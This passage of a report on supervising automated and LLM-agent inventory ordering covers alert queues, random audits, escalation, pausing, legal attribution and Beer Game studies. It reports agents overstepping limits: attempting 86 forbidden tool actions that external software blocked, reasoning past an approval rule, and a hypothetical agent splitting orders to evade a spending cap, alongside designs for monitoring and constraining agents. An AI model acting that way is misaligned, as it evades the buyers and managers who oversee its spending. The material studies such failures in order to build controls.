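| Review by exception | Clean random checks, which justify higher caps | One error that hits many stores, too many errors in the random checks, or a new version of the model |

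Version changes matter most for LLM agents. The supplier of a rented language model may replace it, and the old model's good record is then weak evidence about the new one. A few weeks of parallel running would be sensible after such a change.

Different parts of a company can be at different stages. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build control software around language models, describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. A retailer could let software order tinned soup, with a buyer reviewing only the exceptions, but still require a buyer to approve every order for fish.

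Automatic rerouting takes longer to test because disruptions are rarer than orders. A company with 40 disruptions a quarter would need almost two years to collect 300 cases. It can replay old disruptions through the software, but only if somebody saved the prices and free capacity at the time, which few planners have a reason to do. Planners should probably keep approving reroutes long after buyers have stopped approving orders, and start by handing the software the bookings that are cheap to cancel.

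### How many alerts people can read

Review by exception works only if there are few enough exceptions to read. Consider a chain with 500 stores and 2,000 products in each. Its software makes a million decisions a night, including decisions to order nothing. The chain sets an alert for any product whose latest sales differ from the forecast by more than three standard deviations. If forecast errors follow a normal curve, 0.27% of the decisions raise an alert:

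1,000,000 × 0.0027 = 2,700 alerts

2,700 × 3 minutes = 135 hours

At seven hours of reading a day, that is full-time work for more than 19 people.

Assuming a normal curve is also likely to understate the number of alerts, because real forecast errors tend to include more extreme values. A curve with the same standard deviation and fatter tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) gives about 11,700 alerts, or nearly 590 hours of review. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations leaves 63 alerts under the normal curve but almost 3,600 under the fat-tailed one. A company should therefore count the alerts that each threshold would produce on its own past data before choosing one.

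Slow-moving products trigger trivial alerts. A product that sells once every ten days on average has a standard deviation of about 0.3 units a day, so two sales on the same day are far beyond the threshold. If sales are random, this happens on about one day in 214. A minimum value for alerts removes most of these cases.

Suppose the chain's five reviewers can read 700 alerts a day between them. The chain can choose those 700 by expected loss. Sorting by the number of standard deviations is easy but puts the wrong alerts first. A €40 shampoo order with a 30% chance of error, where an error would lose 20% of the value, has an expected loss of €2.40. A €3,000 fish order with a 10% chance of error and an 80% loss has an expected loss of €240, even if its sales figure looks less strange. The chain can estimate the chances of error from how past alerts of each kind turned out.

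Grouping alerts saves more time than ranking them. If nobody entered a promotion in the system, one product may raise alerts in 400 stores, and a reviewer can deal with all of them in one decision. But a wrong decision then affects all 400 stores, and some alerts in the group may have a different cause. If 40 of the 400 come from tills that counted sales twice, a reviewer who opens five at random has a 59% chance of seeing none of those 40. It helps to split groups by the size and direction of the change before anyone approves them.

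Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, warn that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. They built a prototype that checks what LLM agents do. In each run of its supply-chain example, the agents made 32 tool calls and triggered about nine requests for human review. A script approved every request, so nobody had to read them, but a buyer with several such agents would have many to review.

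### Alerts nobody answers

If five reviewers receive 2,700 alerts a night and leave 2,000 unanswered, the backlog reaches 14,000 after a week, and most of those alerts concern orders that have already gone out. Alerts therefore need an expiry time, and the company has to decide what happens when one expires.

If an alert about an order that has already gone out expires without review, the only loss is the chance to learn from it. When the software is holding the order, however, it needs a default action in case nobody responds by the supplier's deadline. The right default depends on whether ordering too much or too little would do more harm. The software should order the usual quantity of a medicine that a hospital needs, but it may be better to order nothing when the product is a seasonal toy in the last week before Christmas.

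Managers should also count expired alerts. If 74% of alerts expire unread, as they do here, the company is only monitoring those orders after the fact, even if its policy calls this something else. It can fix this by raising the alert threshold, grouping more alerts together, or hiring more reviewers. Asking five people to read four times as fast will only lead them to approve orders without properly reviewing them.

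### Checking decisions that raised no alert

An alert rule can detect only the kinds of error it was written for. A manager can estimate how many other errors there are by checking a random sample of the decisions that raised no alert.

If 1% of those decisions were wrong, the probability that 300 random checks would find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A manager who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit when no errors are found.

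In a system that makes a million decisions a night, an error rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong decisions. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks that find no errors, or 150 hours at three minutes each. A more realistic plan is ten checks a night, which take half an hour. Over a month, that gives 300 checks, enough for a bound of 1% if they find no errors and the error rate stays the same all month.

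Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the bound on the error rate. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, 300 checks that find none support an upper bound of about 1.7%.

How the manager draws the sample matters too:

- It should come from all decisions, including those to order nothing. A sample of orders can't contain the order that the software failed to place because its stock record was wrong.
- It should include extra checks of expensive decisions, with their own error rate, because a plain random sample consists mostly of shampoo.
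- It should cover every store over time. If everything in one of the 500 stores were wrong, 300 random checks would still miss that store 55% of the time.

Random checks are slow to show that software is getting worse. At an error rate of 1%, 300 checks a month find three errors on average. A manager who acts on seven or more will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles, the chance of finding seven or more in a given month is 39%, so the chance that nobody notices for two months is more than one in three. The nightly spending total, returns and cancelled orders can show a large fault sooner.

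### One escalation from start to finish

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, describe an invented scenario in which a supermarket's procurement agent intends to buy $45,000 of goods from a verified supplier. The company's rules require human approval above $10,000. Before acting, the agent looks up the rules that apply, compares the order with them and writes down its reasoning. It concludes that the order needs approval, suspends it and messages the supply chain manager, who approves the order. A log records the agent, the intended action, the rules, the reasoning, the decision and the time.

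The message describes the intended order, names the rules that stopped it and gives the agent's reasoning. It would have to hold more than that before a busy manager could answer it well:

| | In the scenario | What a company should add |
|---|---|---|
| The order | $45,000, verified supplier | Quantity, usual order size, days of stock left |
| The reason | Above $10,000 and irreversible | Which input changed, and since when |
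| The recipient | Supply chain manager | A deputy for holidays and nights |
| The deadline | None | A time before the supplier's daily cut-off |
| The default | None | What the software does if nobody answers |

Suppose the supplier accepts orders until 5 p.m. and the message goes out at 9 a.m. The manager could have until noon to answer, and the deputy until 4 p.m. If neither answers and the usual order is worth $9,000, the software could send that part and hold the other $36,000. But the scenario requires a person to confirm every purchase order, whatever its value, so the only possible default is to send nothing. Read literally, that rule also makes the $10,000 threshold pointless, as Roitman's list of irreversible actions does.

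The message should include the agent's reasoning, but the figures should come first. Bandara and colleagues ran this scenario ten times with different wordings, and the agent got it wrong once. It also failed once in ten runs of another scenario, which tempted it to contact an unverified supplier. In both failures, it found the right rules and recognised the conflict, but then reasoned to the wrong conclusion. A manager who reads such an argument before seeing the stock level may well accept it.

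A success rate of nine in ten runs is too low for a spending limit, and with only ten runs the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. Comparing a 45,000 order with a 10,000 limit requires no judgement, so ordinary code should do it and hold the order even if the agent tries to proceed. Bandara and colleagues recommend a fixed check of this kind as a second safeguard where a company needs certainty. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype, software outside the agents checks each action. In 25 supply-chain runs, the researchers deliberately showed every agent tools it was not allowed to use. The agents attempted 86 forbidden actions, and the prototype refused all of them.

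Bandara and colleagues also report that all 19 escalations were correct. But all 19 came from scenarios in which escalation was the right answer, so they show little about needless escalations. The other 20 runs could have produced false alarms and didn't, but 20 runs is a small sample for a manager worried about 2,700 alerts.

### Tightening the limits after repeated warnings

Ten similar escalations in a month suggest that something has changed, even if any one of them could be a coincidence. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that software should look for such patterns and tighten an agent's limits when they accumulate. In their illustrative example, a purchasing agent negotiating with new suppliers over a quarter repeatedly comes close to revealing confidential information and accepts unusually narrow margins. No single negotiation breaks a rule, but the control software responds to the pattern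 by lowering the amount the agent may commit or by requiring a person's review for new suppliers. Luo and Leon-Garcia didn't test whether tightening limits prevents losses.

In stock ordering, a useful warning sign would be a cluster of orders just below the cap. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a month with one supplier, and normally about two of them fall within 5% of the cap. If nine do so in one month, the agent may be splitting large orders to stay under the cap, since the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 5,000. But a chain that monitors 1,000 suppliers this way will get a false alarm about every five months, so the first response should be mild, such as a lower cap for two weeks and a message to the buyer.

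Software should be allowed to lower an ordering cap by itself, but only a person should be allowed to raise it again. Otherwise a fault that produces false "all clear" signals could remove the limits one by one. This rule adapts Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, in which the control software can't extend its own authority and any change to the overall limits needs separate authorisation.

A company can also apply stricter rules during specific events. One of Bandara and colleagues' rules requires a person to review every switch to another supplier, but only while a supplier is in trouble. That makes sense for the first few switches. In a large disruption, though, the planners would face the same kind of queue as the buyers in the heatwave, and the company would need to rank and group the review requests too.

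### Pausing

A manager who suspects a serious fault needs a way to stop the software, and choosing what to stop matters more than stopping it quickly. A wrong pack size affects one product, and pausing orders for that product causes almost no disruption. A corrupted sales feed may justify pausing every order that depends on it.

Stopping all automatic ordering is unsafe because shops can run out of stock. In the running example, the store sells 20 units a day and orders 200 at a time, so it reorders about every ten days. If other products are similar, the chain places about 100,000 orders a night, and a one-night pause delays them all by a day. The reorder point of 100 units then has to cover five days of sales instead of four. Average sales over five days are 100 units, so the chance of avoiding a stockout falls from 95% to about 50% for each product due to be reordered that night.

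A pause should therefore switch the store to simpler orders instead of stopping orders altogether. The software could repeat the last order that a person or a later check found correct, or use the reorder-point formula with last month's averages. These orders will all be somewhat wrong, but that is usually better than running out of bread.

The company also has to decide what the pause covers. Stopping new orders doesn't stop those already in the outgoing queue. It may not stop changes to existing orders either, so software with bad data could keep cancelling good deliveries. With an LLM agent, the reliable method is to withdraw its access to the ordering system, because the model may misread an instruction to stop.

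If a manager pauses the software during a reroute, after it has cancelled a container's rail slot but before it has booked a truck, the container has no transport. The software should therefore book the truck before cancelling the rail slot, even if the company sometimes pays for both. Anyone who pauses the software should get a list of shipments whose reroutes are unfinished.

### Undoing orders and falling back on people

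A company can delete an order for free until it goes out, and it can extend that period by sending orders later. If the software finishes at 8 p.m. and suppliers collect orders at midnight, the company can hold all orders until 11 p.m. The hold costs little and gives the company three hours to compare the nightly total with its usual size and delete a bad batch.

If a fault begins on Monday and nobody finds it until Thursday, the chain will have placed about 300,000 orders over three nights. A log that records the inputs and software version for each order lets a planner pick out the affected ones. The planner should then call the supplier whose deadline for changes comes first, even if another supplier's orders are larger. Luo and Leon-Garcia include a similar search in an example about emergency services, where people review every report an agent issued during the period when its assessments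 drifted.

Once the goods are moving, the store can keep surplus tins, but surplus fish has to go to other stores that evening.

Corrections must go through the ordering system. Suppose the store has 63 units on hand and 60 on order, and a buyer cancels the 60 by phone without changing the record. The software still counts 123 units, which is above the reorder point, so it orders nothing. The shelf has about three days' stock left and a new order takes four days to arrive, so the longer the record stays wrong, the longer the store will be out of stock.

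If the software is down completely, people have to order by hand. A head office can't do this for the whole chain, since 100,000 orders at one minute each would take 1,667 hours. A store manager could place that store's 200 orders in about three hours and 20 minutes, and could keep this up for a night or two. It would be wiser to start with the 50 products customers would miss most. To order by hand, the store needs a printed list of usual quantities, suppliers' phone numbers and somebody who has placed an order before.

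### Why supervisors lose skill and attention

The person who takes over has usually spent months watching the software do well, which is bad preparation for stepping in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the process and step in when something failed. Skills fade without use, and new operators never acquire them. Yet operators have to step in when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than routine work. Bainbridge also cited watchkeeping studies in which even motivated people couldn't stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

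A buyer's alert queue has the same structure. If 1% of the 2,700 alerts are real errors, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each alert will come across an error about once every five hours. Approving every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, and the reviewer sees this every day.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments and found that people monitored automation poorly mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Experts did this as well as novices, and simple practice didn't fix it. People who used automated advice also overlooked problems the system hadn't flagged and followed advice that was wrong. Most of these experiments used tasks such as flying or process control, where people have seconds or minutes to react. A buyer has hours, which should help, but also has suppliers to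 call and meetings to attend, and competing tasks like these make monitoring worse.

Practice can restore lost skill but does much less for attention. To keep their skill, buyers could each order one product group by hand for a week every quarter while the software runs alongside. The company loses a little accuracy in that group but gets a new comparison between the buyer's orders and the software's. It can also rehearse pausing the software on a quiet night, with one store ordering from the printed list. Bainbridge noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

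The company has to arrange the work so that reviewers stay attentive. Short review sessions with nothing else on the screen are better than alerts that interrupt reviewers throughout the day. Planting errors among the alerts raises the share that deserve a second look and lets the manager count how many of the planted errors reviewers miss. It may also help to show reviewers the stock and sales figures and ask them for a rough quantity before revealing the software's order. This takes longer, so it suits the 20 most expensive alerts of the day better than all 700.

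### Who is responsible for an order nobody approved

If software orders 2,000 units instead of 200 and nobody reviews the order, the supplier will want to know whether it is binding. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) addresses this in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that has no legal force until a state enacts it.

Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it. Article 7 attributes the software's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they haven't agreed, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Attribution can't be denied just because the result was unexpected. The order for 2,000 units would therefore normally be attributed to the retailer, even if another company runs the software. The guide to the law separates attribution from liability, so the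 retailer may still have a claim against the software's provider or be able to rely on general contract law about mistakes.

Under Article 8, which is optional for states, the supplier can't rely on the order if the retailer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer didn't expect it. An order for ten times the usual quantity might meet this test, but one for 300 units instead of 200 almost certainly wouldn't.

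*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses that two businesses could put in their own contract without waiting for legislation. It is a working draft that the European Law Institute hasn't approved. In one option, the software's user can avoid the effects of an "unexpected outcome" only by promptly notifying the other side. One definition of such an outcome is an action that deviates from the parameters the user has set. Under that wording, an order above a retailer's own cap could qualify, but the retailer would find it harder to avoid the effects of a wrong order below the cap. The retailer could also lose its right to object if it left an alert unread for a week.

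The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 covers whether people can understand such a system, avoid over-relying on it and stop it. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Ordinary stock ordering isn't among the high-risk uses in Annex III. The critical-infrastructure entry covers safety components in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, so software that orders tinned soup, or even spare parts for a power company, would normally fall outside it.

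A company can more easily fall under the entry on managing workers by accident. This entry covers systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Software that moves a container from rail to truck does neither, but if it also chooses the driver by ranking drivers on past punctuality, the company probably has a high-risk system.

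These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the start dates for the high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate ordinary ordering software, if that software counts as AI under the Act. A plain reorder-point formula probably doesn't count, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

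## Simulations of ordering agents with and without limits

A company that wants to set limits for an LLM agent needs to know how often the agent orders badly and how much a limit would help. Researchers can study both in a simulation by replaying the same weeks with the same customers, changing one setting and comparing the costs. Both are hard to measure in a real store because each week happens only once.

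### Four agents and no supervisor

Long and colleagues assigned an LLM agent to each of the four roles in the Beer Game. Every week, each agent reads a short text listing its stock, its backlog, the latest incoming order, its own last order and the last delivery it received, then replies with the number of cases to order. No person checks the orders. Customer demand is the same in every run, so any difference between runs comes from the agents' decisions.

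The researchers ran each model 30 times for 25 weeks:

| Model | Mean total cost | Coefficient of variation | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

With GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the most expensive run cost more than twice the average. This much variation makes a short trial almost worthless. A company would need about 78 runs to estimate GPT-5 mini's average cost to within 10% with 95% confidence, even if its customers never changed their behaviour.

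Costs also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Long and colleagues replaced the goal "minimize total costs" with the more specific goal of minimizing the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their own figures for a 20-week game, GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and the Qwen model's by 70%. GPT-5 mini's increase could be chance, but the Qwen model's is too large for that. A company should therefore test the agent again after rewording its instructions, as it would with a new version of the model.

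### Students and a simpler rule

Long and colleagues report that agents in their best set-up had costs 80% lower than student teams in the 20-week game. The Qwen model averaged $652 and the students $3,207. More than 100 students at Georgia Tech had played, in teams of four to eight. The agents in this set-up had a budget cap and saw what customers were buying that week. Long and colleagues don't mention giving the students either of these.

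The students' average is also misleading, because a few teams did very badly. The 11 teams in the comparison spent between $695.50 and $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged $2,142, a third less than the teams' average but more than their median, though its own median may also be lower than its average. The Qwen model without help averaged $728, well below the teams' median but slightly more than the best team spent. Long and colleagues left out one team that spent $208,920, and including it would have made the agents look even better.

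The paper doesn't compare the agent with a fixed rule, which would be a more useful comparison than students because a company considering an LLM agent usually has such a rule already. In Sterman's games, teams' costs were ten times those of a simple rule, so an agent that cut such teams' costs by 80% would still leave them twice as high as the rule's.

Costs could fall much further if each stage followed an even simpler rule and ordered exactly as many cases as the stage below had just requested. Suppose each stage starts with the usual 12 cases, and orders take one week to arrive and beer takes two, as in the agents' instructions. When demand jumps from four cases to eight, each stage keeps receiving four cases for three more weeks. Its stock falls by 3 × 4 = 12 cases, to zero, and stays there. No stage owes any beer, and the whole chain pays $156 to hold stock over the 25 weeks, about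 a tenth of Qwen-3 4B's average cost.

That rule works by luck, because the starting stock exactly covers the gap. If orders took two weeks to arrive, every stage would run short. Still, the result suggests that doing better than students is a weak reason to replace software that already counts what is on order.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders from week to week within one run. Long and colleagues define a second effect, agent bullwhip, which compares the same week across many runs. For stage k in week t, the ratio is:

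Ψₖ(t) = variance across runs of stage k's order ÷ variance across runs of the order from the stage below

Agent bullwhip occurs when this ratio is above 1. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 1 and 16, so the ratio is 16. A fixed rule can produce a severe ordinary bullwhip, but it produces the same one every time, so the variance across runs is zero.

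In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, orders varied only a little at the retailer, more at the wholesaler, and most at the distributor and the factory. The variation also grew from week to week at each stage. Costs can rise quickly as a result. GPT-5 mini's average cost was $2,142 in the 20-week game and $3,927 in the 25-week one. If the two games are otherwise comparable, the last five weeks account for 45% of the cost. A trial of four or five weeks could easily end before these problems appear.

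Long and colleagues then held customer demand at four cases every week. Orders still varied across runs, and the variation was again larger upstream and later in the game. In the standard game, customer demand is also the same in every run, so the variation must come from the agents there too. The constant-demand test shows that it occurs even without a jump in demand.

A simplified model shows why small errors grow. Each stage forecasts demand by averaging past orders, with a weight of λ on the latest one. It aims to keep enough stock on hand and on order to cover θ weeks of that forecast, but makes a random error in setting this target each week. If the target is 10 cases too high this week and correct next week, the stage orders 10 too many and then 10 too few. The stage above treats both as changes in demand and adjusts its own forecast.

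If σⱼ² is the variance of stage j's errors, the variance of stage k's orders across runs is at least:

2 × (σ₁²Γᵏ⁻¹ + σ₂²Γᵏ⁻² + … + σₖ²), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here Γ is the average factor by which one stage multiplies the variance it receives. With a target of four weeks' demand and a weight of 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If all four stages make errors of the same size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 52 times the retailer's. Even if the forecasts never moved, the errors would add up to make the factory's variance four times the retailer's.

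The formula also bears on where to put limits. In this example, at least 70% of the variance at the factory starts with errors at the retailer, whose own orders look the steadiest. A manager who sees wild orders at the factory and limits only the factory would miss the main source of the variance. The model simplifies a good deal by allowing negative orders and assuming that errors at different stages are independent, which is doubtful when all four agents use the same language model. Long and colleagues don't claim that the agents follow this rule.

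### Asking the model many times

Long and colleagues tried to reduce randomness by sampling each order 10 and then 100 times and taking the most common answer. The orders still varied about as much between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median of the samples gave similar results.

They attribute this partly to systematic mistakes. The untrained agents overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on order, and a hundred samples can all contain the same mistake. Such mistakes explain the high costs but not the variation, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would be consistent.

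Their other explanation fits better. Voting reduces the randomness in each order without removing it, and the supply chain amplifies what is left. Suppose the model answers "8 cases" 52% of the time and "20 cases" 48% of the time. A vote among 100 samples will still result in 20 about a third of the time. If two runs order different amounts, their stocks differ from then on, and so do the questions the model is given.

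Many samples can agree on an order because the model makes this mistake consistently, and a manager might wrongly take their agreement as a sign that the order is right.

### What a budget cap achieved

The cap in the 25-week game limited an agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, so if a case costs one unit of budget, an agent can buy at most 368. The cap doesn't limit the size of any single order, so an agent that has bought 150 cases by week 10 could still order 200 more at once, but it couldn't do so again.

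For Qwen-3 4B, the cap reduced the average cost by 22%, to about $1,236, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%. The cost of the most expensive run fell by 45%, to roughly $1,566. With 30 runs each with and without the cap, chance alone would rarely produce a difference in averages of more than about $155. The difference here was about $350, so the cap did help in this game. The figure for the most expensive run is less certain because it compares only one run from each set.

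Elsewhere, the same paper reports a saving of only 3% for Qwen-3 4B under a budget constraint in the 20-week game, where the average cost fell from $728 to $708. If the runs varied as much as in the longer game, chance could produce a gap of up to $95, so the 3% difference may be due to chance.

The sets of runs may also differ in model and lead times. The results table for the 20-week game lists the model as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct rather than Qwen-3 4B, and it isn't clear which label is right. The length of the game is probably the most important difference, because the agents' orders become more erratic over time and a limit on total spending mostly takes effect late. Neither figure is likely to hold for a company that keeps ordering indefinitely.

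Weaker agents gained more from the cap. In the 20-week game, it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. But the cap only removes some of the worst orders and doesn't improve the agent's judgement, so Llama 4 Maverick with a cap still averaged $1,235 in costs, far more than the Qwen model without one.

The main weakness of the test is that the researchers set the cap from total demand, which a company wouldn't know in advance. A company that set the cap in week 4, when customers were buying four cases a week, would have expected to need 100 cases over the 25 weeks and allowed 200. That would have covered the 184 cases customers actually bought, but left almost nothing for rebuilding stock. If demand had risen to 12 cases a week instead of eight, an agent that ordered only what customers bought would have run out of money in week 20.

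The cap may also have given the agents information. The instructions have a space for budget details, and an agent that knows its budget is 368 for 25 weeks can work out that demand will probably exceed four cases a week. Some of the improvement could come from this hint rather than the restriction. A test with a cap that the agents can't see, or one set from a forecast, would separate the two effects.

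Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and a tight one can stop agents from responding to real changes in demand. For the longer game, they report results for only one cap multiple, so managers can't compare settings to choose a sensible one. The experiment also can't show whether it's better to send orders above the cap to a person, because the simulation didn't include human reviewers.

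### Training instead of a cap

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, runs a batch of simulated games, compares the costs that followed each decision, and adjusts the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. Demand during training varied randomly around an average between 5 and 20 cases, so the standard pattern of four cases followed by eight was new to the trained agents.

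| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean total cost | Coefficient of variation | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no cap | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with cap | about $1,236 | 12% | about $1,566 |
| Trained, no cap | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

No trained agent ordered 100 cases or more, even without a cap. The trained model had lower costs than the capped one, but its costs varied no less relative to their average. A company that rents a closed model and can't train it could therefore get most of the improvement in consistency from a cap.

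When the researchers trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the agents ran up higher costs than they had with no training. In the training that led to the $952 result, all four agents shared one model, which learned from every stage's decisions. The paper presents this as training on the costs of the whole supply chain, which isn't quite accurate. The researchers tried four ways of scoring decisions, and the one used for the $952 result also counted only each agent's own later costs.

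The failed version may have failed because each model had less data, or because the four models kept changing as they adapted to one another. The comparison shows that training one shared model works better than training four separate ones, but not that agents have to see the whole chain's costs.

This distinction matters for companies because a retailer and its suppliers rarely share their costs. A retailer could train a shared model in a simulator without anybody's data, but it couldn't make the suppliers use it. Long and colleagues tested the trained model with copies of itself in all four roles, so it might do worse alongside a wholesaler who orders differently.

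They found that adding a cap to the trained model brought only small further gains, and they conclude that a company doesn't need both. This seems wrong for a real company. The simulated game has no double-counted sales or orders for 200 cases when the store needed 200 cans, so it can't show how much a cap would help against such errors. A cap is also easy to add, and a manager can read and change it in a minute, but can see what a model has learned only from the orders it places.

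### A score for autonomy

A cap restricts what an agent may do, but a company might also want to measure how often the agent involves a person. Trumpler and colleagues propose a score for this. They distinguish three kinds of interaction. In delegation a person hands a task to the agent, in consultation the agent asks for information or approval before it continues, and in collaboration the two work on the task together. Only the first two enter the formula:

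autonomy score = w₁ × (tasks the agent set itself ÷ all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks it consulted on ÷ all tasks)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose an agent starts with three tasks from a manager, creates seven more and consults the manager about two of the ten. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75.

A company can log these events automatically and watch for changes, but the score depends on how finely the agent divides its work. If the same agent splits its seven tasks into 17 smaller ones and still consults the manager about two, its score rises to 0.875, although the manager decides as much as before. The formula also counts every task equally, so an agent that asks about ten small soup orders and then places a €5,000 fish order alone looks less autonomous than one that asks only about the fish.

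To test the score, Trumpler and colleagues ran 240 games in their own version of the Beer Game, which lasts 10 weeks. They varied one stage's instructions over five levels, from a user who makes all the decisions to one who only watches, and kept the other three stages at the middle level. They then compared the stage's score with its cost:

| Stage | Mean cost | Change in cost when the score rises by 0.1 | p-value |
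|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€20 | 0.17 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21 | 0.03 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6 | 0.57 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€7 | 0.02 |

More autonomy was associated with lower costs upstream and higher costs downstream, but the evidence is weak. Only the distributor's and the retailer's results have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. Neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.0125, a common adjustment when researchers test four stages at once. A combined test of whether the link changes along the supply chain gives a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers seem to have run it after noticing the pattern. Most autonomy scores were also high, with an average of 0.83, so few agents consulted a lot.

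The simulated user was a short program that approved every request. This kept the experiment simple, but it meant that consulting the user never stopped a bad order or added information. The results can therefore show whether agents behave differently when instructed to ask more often, but not whether a person's answers would help.

The agents also performed poorly at every level. They were told to maintain a service level of at least 95%, but the retailer met only 29% of demand on average. This is partly due to the set-up. The retailer starts with 16 cases, customers want 32 in the first four weeks, and an order takes at least four weeks to arrive. Unless deliveries were already on the way, the retailer was bound to run out. An order placed after week 6 can't arrive before the game ends, so ordering decisions have little time to affect the result.

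Trumpler and colleagues recommend more autonomy upstream and stricter human oversight close to the customer. They suggest that proactive agents are more useful upstream, where uncertainty is greater, and that agents near the customer may overreact, but their experiment can't establish this. In the simplified model of agent bullwhip, an error at the retailer passes through every stage above it, while an error at the factory goes no further, which is a better reason for the same advice.

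### Which mistakes the agents make

The Beer Game shows how errors spread but makes it hard to isolate a single bad decision. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on simpler problems, to see whether they make the same mistakes researchers have found in people.

In the simplest problem, a seller orders once for a single day and loses whatever is left over. Suppose a bakery pays €1 for a roll and sells it for €4, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A missing roll costs €3 in lost profit and an unsold one costs €1, so the bakery should order enough to meet demand on 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of days, which is 75 rolls. People tend to order too close to the average of 50. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchoring factor α:

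order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An α of 0 is ideal and an α of 1 means ordering the average. GPT-4o scored between 0.925 and 1, depending on how the question was worded. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which means it moved away from the average in the wrong direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

If the models behaved the same way at the bakery, GPT-4.1 would order about 65 rolls, GPT-4o about 50 and DeepSeek-V3 about 41. Their expected profits would be about 2%, 11% and 21% below the best possible. None of these orders looks strange, so neither a cap nor an alert for unusual quantities would catch them. A manager could find the bias only by comparing many orders with what later sold.

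Instructing Qwen-2.5-72B to reflect more carefully reduced its α from 0.7 to 0.255. The models also chased the previous day's demand less than people did. Describing the same decision in terms of losses instead of profits didn't reverse their attitude to risk, although earlier work on language models had suggested it might.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model that showed no anchoring, did worst of the five in the Beer Game. Zhao and colleagues measured the bullwhip effect as a ratio of standard deviations, and the model's ratios of 19 and 29 were the highest. A good result on one kind of ordering is therefore weak evidence about another. A company that has tested an agent on ordering bread for a single day should test it again on ordering tins that take weeks to arrive.

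Showing the agents information about their partners reduced the bullwhip effect for Qwen-2.5-72B, from 13.8 to 4.5 by one measurement and from 23.1 to 10.7 by the other. With GPT-4o the ratio fell almost to zero, an excellent score, because the model began copying its partners' orders, but an agent that does this will copy its partners' mistakes too. In tests by Long and colleagues, telling agents what customers were buying helped every model, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis made the more advanced models perform worse than they did with the current figure alone.

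Another test let stock carry over between periods and made delivery times random. GPT-4.1 ran out of stock in 25% of periods and Qwen-2.5-72B in 26%. But Qwen-2.5-72B held almost three times as much stock to achieve this, and its average cost was 649, against 332 for GPT-4.1, differences that a manager tracking only stockouts would have missed.

None of these simulations covers rerouting itself. The closest is a network in *AIM-Bench* where the agent can buy from an ordinary supplier or pay more for a faster one, much like choosing between rail and truck. In that network, GPT-4.1 ran out of stock in 23% of periods and DeepSeek-V3 in 47%. But the agent chooses before anything ships, so the test doesn't cover cancelling a rail slot or losing a truck to another customer.

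### A year with a vending machine

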